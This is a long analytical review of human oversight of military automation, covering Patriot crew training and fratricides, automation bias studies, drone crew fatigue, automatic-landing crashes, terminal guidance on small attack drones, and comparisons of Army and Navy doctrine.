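The Army also tried out a larger team at battalion level, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled on a warship's combat information centre. If the trial succeeded, this team would take over firing decisions from the two people in the battery's van. A larger team might understand the air battle better, but its members would have to agree quickly. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado shootdown at less than 10 seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute.

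The Army tested the new centre together with the PDB-6 software in 2006. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare for months. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the performance objectives. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The test was a poor trial of the new centre because nobody could tell how a well-trained team would have done with it.

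Hawley wrote that by 2017 courses and unit training had not become substantially longer, and that most changes had simply been added to an old curriculum. Soldiers still left console jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met something they had not trained for. Crews may therefore have learned to recognise the mistakes of 2003 without becoming much better at diagnosing new ones.

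Crews may also have stopped using automatic mode. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), Patriot still has this mode, but the Army no longer uses it because of past fratricides. If so, an operator has to approve every shot. This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that ballistic missiles require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Upgrades may have made semi-automatic mode more capable since he formed this view, or the report may have simplified what crews do during a missile raid.

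### How crews rank their own problems

For their 2019 study, Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. They chose eight problems from the research literature, checked them with the Army's air defence school, and wrote each on a card. Every soldier sorted the cards by how much each problem could harm a mission, then explained the order. The researchers also observed nine training sessions and reviews. They left three participants out of the rankings below, in which 8 is the most harmful.

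| Problem | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Failure to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 4.8 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 | 4 | 1.8 |
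| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Managing the settings and the firing at the same time | 2.8 | 2 | 2.0 |

At least half of the soldiers put incomplete understanding of the system at the top. For example, an operator may know which setting to change after a particular message but not what the change does to the system. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew, particularly on deployment, when they had the time and equipment to study the system in depth. The researchers also asked which single skill would help most. Of the 31 answers, eight concerned knowledge of the system and seven critical or adaptive thinking.

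This supports Hawley's complaint about rote drills and comes from a wider group than his own team. It also fits Bainbridge's claim that a person needs to understand a process to deal with an unfamiliar fault. However, soldiers ranked automation bias second from last, while Hawley considered it a major contributor to the shootdowns.

Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily in training that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire. But they disagreed about automation bias more than about any other problem. The most common score they gave it was 1, the lowest possible, but at least one soldier gave it an 8. The warrant officers, who are the branch's technical specialists, worried about it more than other soldiers, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

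### Training that worked, or bias that crews cannot see

The low score for automation bias may mean that training worked. These soldiers joined or stayed in a branch that had lived through the shootdowns, and their instructors had told them plainly that the software makes mistakes. That history and instruction probably had some effect.

They may also have been unable to see their own bias. An operator who accepts a wrong label and never learns of the error will remember the decision as correct. Hawley had similarly criticised the Army's heavy use of questionnaires in tests because operators new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know". The warrant officers' greater concern fits this explanation, since they know more about how the system fails. But many of them train or evaluate crews, so they may worry more because their job includes finding other people's errors. The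 soldiers did see at least one weakness, since they ranked their own incomplete understanding first.

A low score could also be a result of the ranking method. Every soldier had to put something near the bottom, so a low rank does not mean that a problem is rare or harmless. The problems overlap, and soldiers described poor knowledge of the system as a cause of automation bias. An operator who does not realise that a maintenance fault is affecting the radar has no reason to doubt what it shows. A soldier who ranked incomplete understanding first may have thought that fixing it would largely fix automation bias too.

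A card sort cannot show whether soldiers who consider themselves immune to wrong labels are right. Researchers would have to give crews simulated tracks with some wrong labels, count how many each soldier accepted, and compare that number with his own estimate. If the soldiers who considered themselves immune accepted as many wrong labels as the others, their confidence would be misplaced.

The soldiers' confidence about identifying tracks also needs checking. Some ranked this low as a problem because the process has redundancy and no soldier has to identify a track alone. But before the F/A-18 shootdown, operators at three posts agreed that there was a missile when there was none.

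### Watches of 12 to 24 hours

None of the eight cards mentioned boredom, loss of vigilance or fading skill, so the soldiers could not rank the problems that most concerned Vane and Bainbridge. The researchers did identify vigilance as an essential skill, and reported that operators in theatre typically serve for 12 to 24 hours at a time.

They did not specify how much of this time an operator spends watching the screen. Watching for even a quarter of a 12-hour period would exceed Mackworth's longest laboratory watch, though an operator could take breaks.

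Crews do not usually practise such long watches at home, so they have little chance to develop this skill before they deploy. Training exercises concentrate on air battles, which keep crews busy. A new operator's first long watch may therefore come when real aircraft are overhead.

The more experienced soldiers recognised that people rely more on automation as their vigilance fades over a long period at the console. This is another possible reason for the low score, since a soldier who judged his own automation bias by how he behaves in a busy two-hour exercise might underestimate it for the eleventh hour of a quiet night.

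Being under attack probably helps people stay alert. In Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* (2026), Chief Warrant Officer Noel Del Real, of the command responsible for Army air defence in the Middle East, says that soldiers enter a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode" once they accept that they are the enemy's main target. This is plausible, since the threat of an electric shock reduces the decline in vigilance over time in laboratory experiments. However, Del Real was describing his own soldiers and offered no measurements.

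His command had shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months, or about three a day across all its units. Many would have come in large raids, so even in this war a crew could spend long periods waiting.

### Deployments and the supply of experienced crews

Recent official information covers how many months soldiers spend away from home, but not how many hours they spend at the console. The Pentagon's goal is three days at home for every day deployed, with a "red line" at two. Army Times' *Army looks to ease burden on missile defense soldiers* (2020) reported that Patriot soldiers were getting about 1.8. By late 2023 the situation had worsened. In *Regional Missile Defense Assets*, his written testimony to Congress, Army Major General Gainey (2023) said the Patriot force had missed the goal for several years and that many deployments had run longer than planned. Defense News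 (2023) reported that he told the same hearing every Patriot unit was below the red line. Another general said a few days later that air defenders were getting less than one day at home for each day away.

Little data has been public since then. The Pentagon said that its data on deployment tempo were classified (Winkie, 2024, *Pentagon won’t say if troop deployment tempo exceeds recommended goal*). An Army spokesperson said that publishing the air defence figures would harm "readiness and safety" (Nieberg, 2024, *Army more than doubled soldiers re-assigned to its ‘most deployed formation’*). In July 2025, General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, said that a Patriot battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days, and called Patriot the Army's "most stressed force element" (TWZ, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*). Soldiers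 who had served all 500 days would need more than four years at home to meet the Pentagon's goal.

Officials have given different accounts of whether frequent and unpredictable deployments are making soldiers leave Patriot units. *Additional Patriot force structure may be needed to meet demand* (Sherman, 2021) reported Pentagon concern that they were. In 2023, Gainey said that retention among air defenders was high and that all their units were meeting the Army's goals. In 2024, the head of the Army's personnel command told Nieberg that retention was going well but recruiting was harder.

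Retention may have improved between 2021 and 2023, but a good retention rate does not guarantee experienced crews. A sergeant who re-enlists and moves to a staff job counts as retained even though his crew has lost him, and Hawley was complaining about this kind of move. Similarly, the Army had 7,800 air defence soldiers for 7,479 positions in 2024, but the 7,800 included trainees and people between assignments.

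The Army plans to add three Patriot battalions between 2029 and 2031, which should eventually spread deployments across more units. At first, though, the expansion could leave existing crews less experienced. Major Peter Mitchell, an air defence officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, points out that each new battalion must take its experienced leaders from existing units and the training school. He adds that constant operations in the Middle East are already using up training time. His article is an opinion piece, but the point about leaders is hard to dispute, since the Army cannot recruit sergeants who already have years of Patriot experience.

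The Army has also decided to merge the separate specialties for operating Patriot's consoles and its launchers from 1 October 2026. *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Army hoped to recruit about 300 people before then. A commentary in Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) warns that the merger doubles each soldier's mental workload in a branch where burnout is already a serious concern.

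"Doubles" is a guess, and learning about the launchers might give console operators some of the understanding that Drzymala's soldiers thought most important. But unless the Army lengthens the training, the extra material will leave operators less time to practise judging tracks.

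## Evidence from drone units

Crews in the two Patriot studies answered questions about long watches but were not tested before and after one. In 2005 the U.S. Air Force ran such tests on crews of the Predator, the armed remotely piloted aircraft that preceded the Reaper. Software does much of the flying on these large drones, but on a small attack drone it takes over only for the last few seconds, if at all, so automation changes the pilot's job differently on each type.

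### Boredom and fatigue in Predator crews

Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, studied 28 people who worked on Predator missions over Afghanistan and Iraq from a base in Nevada. Two-thirds rated the job at least moderately boring. The rate was 92 percent among pilots and 62 percent among sensor operators, who aim the camera. Bainbridge's argument would predict this difference, since software had taken over more of the pilot's work, but with only 12 pilots and 13 sensor operators, it could easily be due to chance.

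After a shift of about eight hours, the crew members' average reaction time on a button-pressing test was 11 percent longer. For someone who normally reacts in a quarter of a second, that is less than 30 milliseconds, too little to matter in most engagements. The pilots also took a simulator test in which they had to change altitude, heading and airspeed at a steady rate. The results were more worrying, because their airspeed errors nearly tripled after a shift, though their control of altitude did not get worse. The display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but pilots had to work out the rate for airspeed themselves. Casner's airline pilots had also done worst on tasks that required thinking as well as steering.

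People who were more bored reacted more slowly (correlations of about 0.4), both before and after the shift. But boredom did not predict how much a person slowed down during the shift, so it may not have caused the slowing. Fatigue is an obvious alternative. More than half of the group met the survey's criteria for a sleep disorder linked to shift work, compared with 7 percent of 44 crew members from radar aircraft, who also deployed often. The Predator crews had been working rotating shifts at a wartime pace for more than three years, which could exhaust people regardless of automation. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of watching a screen from that of shift-work fatigue.

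Changing the shift schedule did not solve the problem. For *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (2008), Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues questioned Predator crews again in December 2006. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*, fatigue was "essentially unchanged", and nearly half of the crew members exceeded the threshold for excessive sleepiness. The sample was 66 people, according to AviationPros' *Research from A.P. Tvaryanas and co-authors in the Area of Fatigue Published*.

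A larger Air Force survey, also summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, covered more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011. The Global Hawk is a reconnaissance drone that largely flies itself, but 44 percent of its pilots reported high stress, compared with 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots, so more automation had not obviously made the job less stressful. The crews blamed long hours, changing shifts and too few staff as well as the "mind numbing" task of watching sensor feeds, so automation was at most part of the cause.

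Drone crews can relieve one another during a mission, which a pilot in a cockpit usually cannot do, but the new crew has to take over a situation it has not been following. Thompson and colleagues cite a 1959 experiment in which air traffic controllers performed much worse during their first five minutes in charge. They also describe a 1998 study of Army drone operators, whose target detection and reactions at night got worse on flights of eight to ten hours but not on three-hour flights. The operators still preferred longer turns because they felt they understood the battlefield better. Shorter turns limit fatigue but require more handovers, and the crew may miss something during each one.

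### Four hours with four vehicles

Researchers at MIT tried to reproduce the boredom without the lost sleep. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, had 39 people each supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours and obtained usable data from 30. Software planned the routes, and the participants reviewed its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, identified targets and approved attacks. They sat three to a room with snacks, books, phones and a spare screen for browsing the internet.

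The required work took less than 2 percent of the operators' time, but they found enough to do to fill 11 percent. They gave the simulation their full attention for 34 percent of the session, divided their attention between it and something else for 22 percent, and ignored it for 44 percent. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. However, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reported that reactions to the system's prompts generally became faster. Practice may explain this. The faster reactions also suggest that a bored operator can still respond quickly to a prompt, but a wrong label on a Patriot screen does not provide one.

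Participants who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles did worse at following targets they had already found. The software tracked targets well by itself, and the participants' extra instructions interrupted it. For each extra percentage point of time spent working the controls, tracking fell by about 0.6 points. Watching closely was associated with slightly better tracking. A bored operator who looks for something to do may therefore make a capable machine perform worse.

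The best performer ignored the simulation for 12 percent of the session. The runner-up spent much of two hours in a political argument with the person beside him, yet scored almost as well. Accounts of how long he was distracted range from just under a third of the session to 45 percent. During the argument he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour, or once every 86 seconds, which was often enough for a task with one new target an hour. If he glanced at a silent Patriot display at the same rate and at even intervals, he would have about a 35 percent chance of looking in the 30 seconds after a missile appeared.

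The amount of distraction also depends on who is watching. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, describes a follow-up experiment in which nine students each completed two four-hour sessions. The students ignored the simulation only 12 percent of the time. They were unusually resistant to boredom, and the researchers paid them $400 each, compared with $125 for the single session in the earlier experiment. Chimes reminding them to pay attention had no overall benefit, though they may have helped the most distracted student.

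Neither experiment tested whether people would notice a convincing error. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, a colour code told participants whether a target was hostile. They had to stay available for four hours but rarely had reason to doubt what the screen showed.

### Landing by hand and by computer

Landing a large drone used to require a skill that automation has largely replaced. In 2009 the Air Force still had a fully qualified pilot land every Predator and Reaper by hand, from a station beside the runway, because the satellite link to the United States added a delay. The Army's Shadow drone could already land itself, according to The Register (2009).

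StrategyPage's *Cylons 1, Humans 0* (2009) reported, without giving figures, that the Army found its software made safe landings more often than human pilots did. FlightGlobal quoted the marketing director of General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, as saying there was proof that automatic take-off and landing reduce the possibility of human error. He was promoting the feature, but the claim is plausible because a computer on the aircraft does not have to rely on delayed video, as a remote pilot does.

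Published accident rates are not a fair test. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, discuss a comparison in which the Predator had 14.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, the U-2 spy plane 3.0 and the A-10 attack jet 1.6. They object that the Predator was new, and that accident rates generally fall as a fleet gains experience. Flight hours are also a poor measure of landing risk. An aircraft that flies for 20 hours at a time lands 5,000 times in 100,000 hours, while one that flies for two hours at a time lands 50,000 times.

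The comparison would be difficult even if armed forces published accidents per landing. Pilots may take over from the computer because the weather is bad or the approach has gone wrong, so the landings they make by hand would be harder than average.

Automatic landing can reduce accidents overall even if it leaves pilots badly out of practice. Suppose practised pilots crash once in 500 manual landings. The computer crashes once in 5,000 landings, but a pilot has to take over in one landing out of 100, and out-of-practice pilots crash in one takeover out of 20. The fleet would then have about one crash in 1,400 landings, compared with one in 500 before, yet more than 70 percent of its crashes would follow a takeover. Anyone who read only the accident reports might conclude that automation had made landing more dangerous. In this example, pilots would have to crash in 18 percent of takeovers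 to cancel the benefit.

Some of the best-documented failures involve the British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone designed to land itself. In October 2014 a civilian crew overrode part of the automatic landing system to land the drone before bad weather arrived. Its computer registered a landing while the drone was still in the air and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* reports that the crew had received no alert and thought everything was ready for landing.

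A second Watchkeeper crashed in very similar circumstances a year later, after the ground equipment for automatic landing had failed. The drone hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). The officer supervising the flight had not put on a headset, so he could not fully discuss the problem with the crew. The Defence Safety Authority's official inquiry (2016) found no evidence that he had received any training for the role beyond one course. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, a crew lost control of another Watchkeeper in 2018 after overriding an automatic go-around, in which a drone abandons its landing and climbs away.

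The crews in the first two crashes needed to know what the rest of the software would do once part of it was missing or overridden, and practice at steering would probably not have prevented either crash. Such knowledge may have been too much to expect of them. After another loss, in March 2017, a British general wrote that the ministry and the manufacturer, Thales, had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of Watchkeeper, according to Janes.

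A Reaper crash at Kanoya, Japan, in August 2023 shows how a takeover can go wrong even when the pilot lands well. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on approach, so he took control and touched down normally. He moved the throttle to idle, as the procedure required. Three seconds after touchdown, the control link failed, and the aircraft's computer applied full power and took off again.

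The crew had 15 seconds before the link returned. They could have pushed the throttle forward to match the computer's setting, or switched off the ground transmitter to keep the computer in control. They saw that the aircraft was going around but did not realise that its lost-link program was flying it, despite a loud beep, a red warning and a change in the camera picture. When the link came back, control reverted to the pilot's throttle, which was still at idle, and the aircraft stalled within four seconds. The pilot applied full power seven seconds later but raised the nose too steeply, and the aircraft hit the runway.

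The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper, was qualified to instruct, and had flown 19 sorties in the previous 30 days. The investigators did not report how many of those ended in a manual landing, or how often he had rehearsed losing the link at touchdown. If he had been landing automatically, the aircraft would not have come back under the control of a throttle set to idle when the link returned. By taking over, he corrected the high approach but became dependent on a link that had been failing daily.

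Automation can also move the mistake to an earlier stage. A U.S. border agency lost an MQ-9, the same type as the Reaper, after a trainee chose an automatic landing profile that did not allow for construction on the runway. The instructor did not notice the problem either, according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*. They abandoned the landing just before touchdown, but the wheels struck a trench. The crew needed little conventional landing skill, but they did need to check a menu choice against what they knew about the runway.

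### Terminal guidance on small attack drones

Both sides in Ukraine use small attack drones in large numbers. The pilot is busy for the whole flight, which may last only minutes, unlike someone watching an empty screen through the night. The flight is hardest at the end, when jamming is often strongest and a drone that dives low may lose its signal behind a building or a hill.

Automatic terminal guidance takes over this last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target in the video and marks it. A computer on the drone stores the target's appearance, looks for the target in each new picture, and steers to keep it in the right part of the frame. The drone can therefore continue after the link fails.

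A drone flying at 25 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from a vehicle needs 20 seconds to arrive. If it holds its course, an error of 5 degrees will make it miss by 44 metres, and a vehicle driving at 36 km/h will have moved 200 metres. Even a skilled pilot cannot correct this without a link. While the link still works, the pilot must steer the final dive quickly and accurately using a poor picture, and terminal guidance does most of that steering for him. A novice can probably learn to mark a target much sooner than to hit a moving one by hand.

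| Part of the attack | Pilot steering throughout | Pilot using terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds the target in the video | The same |
| Choice of target | Can keep checking until the last moment | Must decide before the link fails, often from farther away |
| Release | Commits gradually by continuing the dive | Commits when he locks on, unless the link survives |
| Final steering | Needs fast, practised hand control | The computer steers |
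| Recovery | Can correct an error or turn away while the link works | Must notice a bad lock and cancel it before the link fails |

Choosing a target may become harder because the pilot has to do it earlier. A camera that is 640 pixels wide and has a 90-degree view covers a strip 1,000 metres across at a distance of 500 metres. A 7-metre vehicle then spans fewer than five pixels, compared with about 22 at 100 metres. A better camera would help, but with any camera an earlier lock means a less detailed view. The pilot might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, or a decoy for a real vehicle. If he waits for a clearer picture, jamming may cut the link before he can lock on.

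The computer can also lose the target or switch to something similar nearby, such as another vehicle or a patch of shadow. A pilot who has kept up his hand flying may be able to rescue the attack, but only if the link still works. Manual practice is therefore most valuable where tracking often fails but the link survives, and least valuable under the heavy jamming that armies want terminal guidance to overcome.

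Hit rates, especially those manufacturers advertise, can mislead. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 48 hit something. The hit rate is 80 percent of the locked drones but only 48 percent of those launched, and neither figure measures how many hit the intended target. A fair trial of terminal guidance would give novices and experienced pilots the same targets and jamming, with and without the guidance. If guidance lowers the skill needed, the gap between the two groups should be smaller with it. The trial should also include friendly vehicles and decoys, because novices using guidance might hit targets as often as experienced pilots but still be worse at choosing them.

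### One operator, many drones

A pilot who has to steer constantly can fly only one drone. When the computer steers, the pilot has time to look after more than one, and the number depends on how long each drone can fly unaided. If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then fly alone for seven and a half minutes, one person working without a pause could look after 16.

Experiments have found similar limits for highly automated vehicles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirecting missiles in flight could handle up to 16 before their performance fell. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a limit of 17 aircraft. Other researchers found lower limits for drones, particularly when the operator had to do more by hand.

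Judgement can deteriorate before an operator reaches the limit. The people in the missile study often chose a missile that was good enough for a new target instead of the best one available. That may be a sensible way to save time when any of several missiles will do. Settling for good enough is much more dangerous when an operator must decide whether a vehicle is hostile, because an identification that seems good enough may be wrong.

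Chen and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment in which people had to find and shoot at targets while managing a ground robot and answering messages. They performed worse when they had too many demanding tasks at once, but they could concentrate better on the difficult ones when the robot drove itself much of the time. In a 2008 study of fault-finding, an automatic aid improved performance on both the main task and the secondary one. Yet about half of the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and those with the most automation did worse when they had to return to manual work. Automation that helps one person manage more machines can therefore make that person less able to deal with a machine that fails.

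Armies also hope that automation will let less specialised people do the job. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman and colleagues expected control of robotic vehicles to pass from a few specially trained soldiers to many, some of them on the move and under fire. Such soldiers may need very little skill while everything works. But with 16 drones, faults will be fairly frequent. If each drone has a 2 percent chance of a fault in any hour, the chance of at least one fault among them is about 28 percent.

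If one drone develops a fault and the operator spends three minutes flying it by hand, five or six of the remaining 15 will need his attention before he finishes. He can abandon the faulty drone, let the others wait, or approve whatever the software proposes for them without looking closely.

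## Comparisons between weapon systems, services and users

How well an operator copes with one faulty drone while 15 others wait can depend on his software, training and orders. To find out which matters most, researchers would ideally compare crews that supervise automation well with crews that supervise it badly. The public studies fall short of that, mostly because they lack data on how often crews succeed.

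### Twenty-eight weapons and four failures

The catalogue behind *Meaning-less Human Control* covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons, 11 defend a wider area, and six mainly intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts recorded how manufacturers and others describe each system's automation, how upgrades have changed it, and, where they could find the figures, the system's response time and how many targets it can handle at once. They then looked closely at four systems (Aegis, Patriot and the Russian-made Buk and Tor) whose crews had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

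They conclude that human control has become "increasingly meaningless". They mean that operators cannot deliberate about a target, because the weapons are too fast and complex and the job is too demanding. They also mean that control has shrunk over the decades, as successive upgrades each gave the machine a few more tasks. In their view, states have come to accept operators' reduced role as normal without openly debating it.

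The catalogue best supports the point about speed, since many of the short-range weapons reportedly react within about six seconds. It is weaker evidence of what operators do, because Bode and Watts had not watched the weapons in use. They acknowledge that they did not know the rules of engagement, under which crews may seldom use an automatic mode advertised in a brochure.

Showing that control is shrinking would also require measuring it at two dates. Some upgrades in the catalogue both add automation and help the operator. Watts and Bode report that the Dutch Goalkeeper gun received algorithms that detect and switch targets faster, along with a display that lets the operator track fast boats by hand. The French Crotale gained a thermal camera, which a sales manager for its manufacturer said could tell a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. If he is right, the camera gives crews the kind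 of independent evidence that was missing in several shootdowns.

The choice of case studies is a bigger problem, because all four systems had been involved in disasters and so cannot show what distinguishes a crew that fails from one that succeeds. Suppose 20 of the 28 weapons give their crews less than ten seconds, and four of those 20 have had a notorious accident. Those four would all have rushed crews, but so would the 16 that had no such accident. The catalogue does include Phalanx and Iron Dome, which some campaigners consider adequately controlled, but Bode and Watts did not study their crews in the same depth.

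The failures also differ. Bode and Watts think the Patriot crews trusted their machine too much and the crew of the Vincennes trusted theirs too little. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a cruise missile. Iranian officials said the operator could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts suspect the weapon was in manual mode, because its software would probably not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. They also consider their cases representative of others such as Korean Air Lines Flight 007, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot that airliner down in 1983. People under pressure evidently misidentify aircraft even when automation has not reduced their role.

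Bode and Watts establish that some operators have a veto they can hardly use. It is still an open question whether this is true of air defence in general and whether it is getting worse. To find out, researchers would have to choose engagements by a fixed rule, such as every tenth alert in a year, and include the uneventful ones.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the organisation matters as well as the weapon's speed and complexity, so two services with similar weapons can have different problems. Aegis gives its crew much the same choices between manual and automatic operation as Patriot does.

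The Army and the Navy taught their crews to use these choices differently. 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Training relied on rote drills, and the weapon's apparent success in 1991 encouraged crews to trust it. On an Aegis ship, several officers and sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and advised crews to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a doubtful contact.

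Policies like these could affect trust. The default mode determines what happens if the operator does nothing. Staffing determines how many people examine a track and whether they have separate sources of information. In training, operators learn whether to interpret a missing reply as a sign of an enemy or of a broken radio. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army's choices favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's choices favoured human decisions.

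An operator approved the shot at the British Tornado, so operating mode alone does not explain the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, wrote that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The evidence that the Navy was more sceptical is weaker. In the same 1991 manual, the Navy told crews that if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". It also told them to train until their actions became "almost second nature", which sounds much like the drilling that investigators criticised in the Army. In December 2024, a month after the CSET study appeared, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet. The crew did not know that the ship's identification system was failing, a kind of fault the Navy had warned crews about in 1991.

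The two weapons differ in more than doctrine. An Aegis ship has a much larger team at its consoles, and the crews were working in different settings. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* puts the traffic over Iraq in the first 30 days of the 2003 war at more than 4,000 friendly flights for each ballistic missile attack. The Vincennes was in a gun battle when it fired. Any of these differences could affect how often a crew makes a mistake, and so could chance, because there have been so few shootdowns.

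Comparing armies that use the same weapon would be a better test of doctrine. The armies that own Patriot probably differ in how they select crews and how much they tell crews to trust the software. Researchers could give crews from several countries the same simulated air battles, with some false missiles mixed in. If equally experienced crews from the more sceptical armies identified more of the false missiles without rejecting more real ones, doctrine would be a likely reason.

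In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) offers another explanation for both weapons, which is that the people who wrote the software had too little contact with the people who used it. In 1991 a Patriot computer lost precision in tracking incoming missiles after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A more sceptical crew could not have restored the precision, but someone who knew how crews worked might have hurried the correction.

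In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. ARI therefore wants the government to review design choices before it awards a contract. That makes sense for a weapon's speed and what its displays show, which are hard to change later. But policy can still change some of these conditions. The Army's reforms after 2003, for example, tightened control over firing decisions without replacing Patriot.

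### A public survey and 236 cadets

People also start the job with their own beliefs about computers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether experience with AI affects how much people rely on it. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by shape. They practised on five pictures, with feedback, and then classified ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of these ten.

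After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. About half of the advice was therefore wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimated that people with the lowest combined scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with higher scores, then fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some experience rely on it too much,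 and those who know it well are more selective about when they rely on it.

However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who rarely changes an answer may have good judgement or may just be stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice more accurately, at nearly 70 percent compared with about 50 percent. But only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data for the top of the knowledge scale.

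Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and they saw no reason to expect such people to do it differently. But participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had little to lose by taking advice. A trained operator should be harder to mislead because he can check the machine's answer against his own knowledge, but he may also have seen it be right for months, which should make him more likely to trust it when it is wrong. The survey cannot show which effect is stronger.

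Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice for themselves, cadets changed to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

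Military education may have helped, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and took the test three years later. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but the cadets may have been more motivated or more careful to begin with. In this analysis, AI background did not clearly predict who would follow wrong advice. That fits poorly with the earlier curve, though the researchers had only 870 cases and did not look for one.

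The cadets are more like a weapons crew than the public is, but they judged only ten pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so they had no time to become complacent. The experiment also tested whether people accept bad advice from a machine, not whether they notice a danger when the machine gives no warning.

### The case for removing the human check

Someone who favours more automation could accept most of this evidence and conclude that armies should stop asking crews to approve or veto individual shots. People cause many of the errors. Aboard the Vincennes, the computer correctly measured the airliner's climb while the crew reported a descent, so more trust in the machine might have saved 290 lives. Engineers can also correct the software in every battery, while a crew loses an experienced sergeant's skill when he changes jobs. Hawley called the area between manual control and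 fully reliable automation the "dangerous middle ground", and an army could leave it by automating more.

Bode and Watts's findings can also support the case for removing an operator's veto. If the veto is already meaningless, an army loses no safety by removing it. Bode and Watts object that junior personnel often take the blame for design failures, and removing the veto might treat them more fairly. But they conclude that states should not develop autonomous weapons unless operators can understand the targeting system, grasp the situation and question the machine's choices. A state's choice between these conclusions will depend partly on whether it thinks it can do without the weapon.

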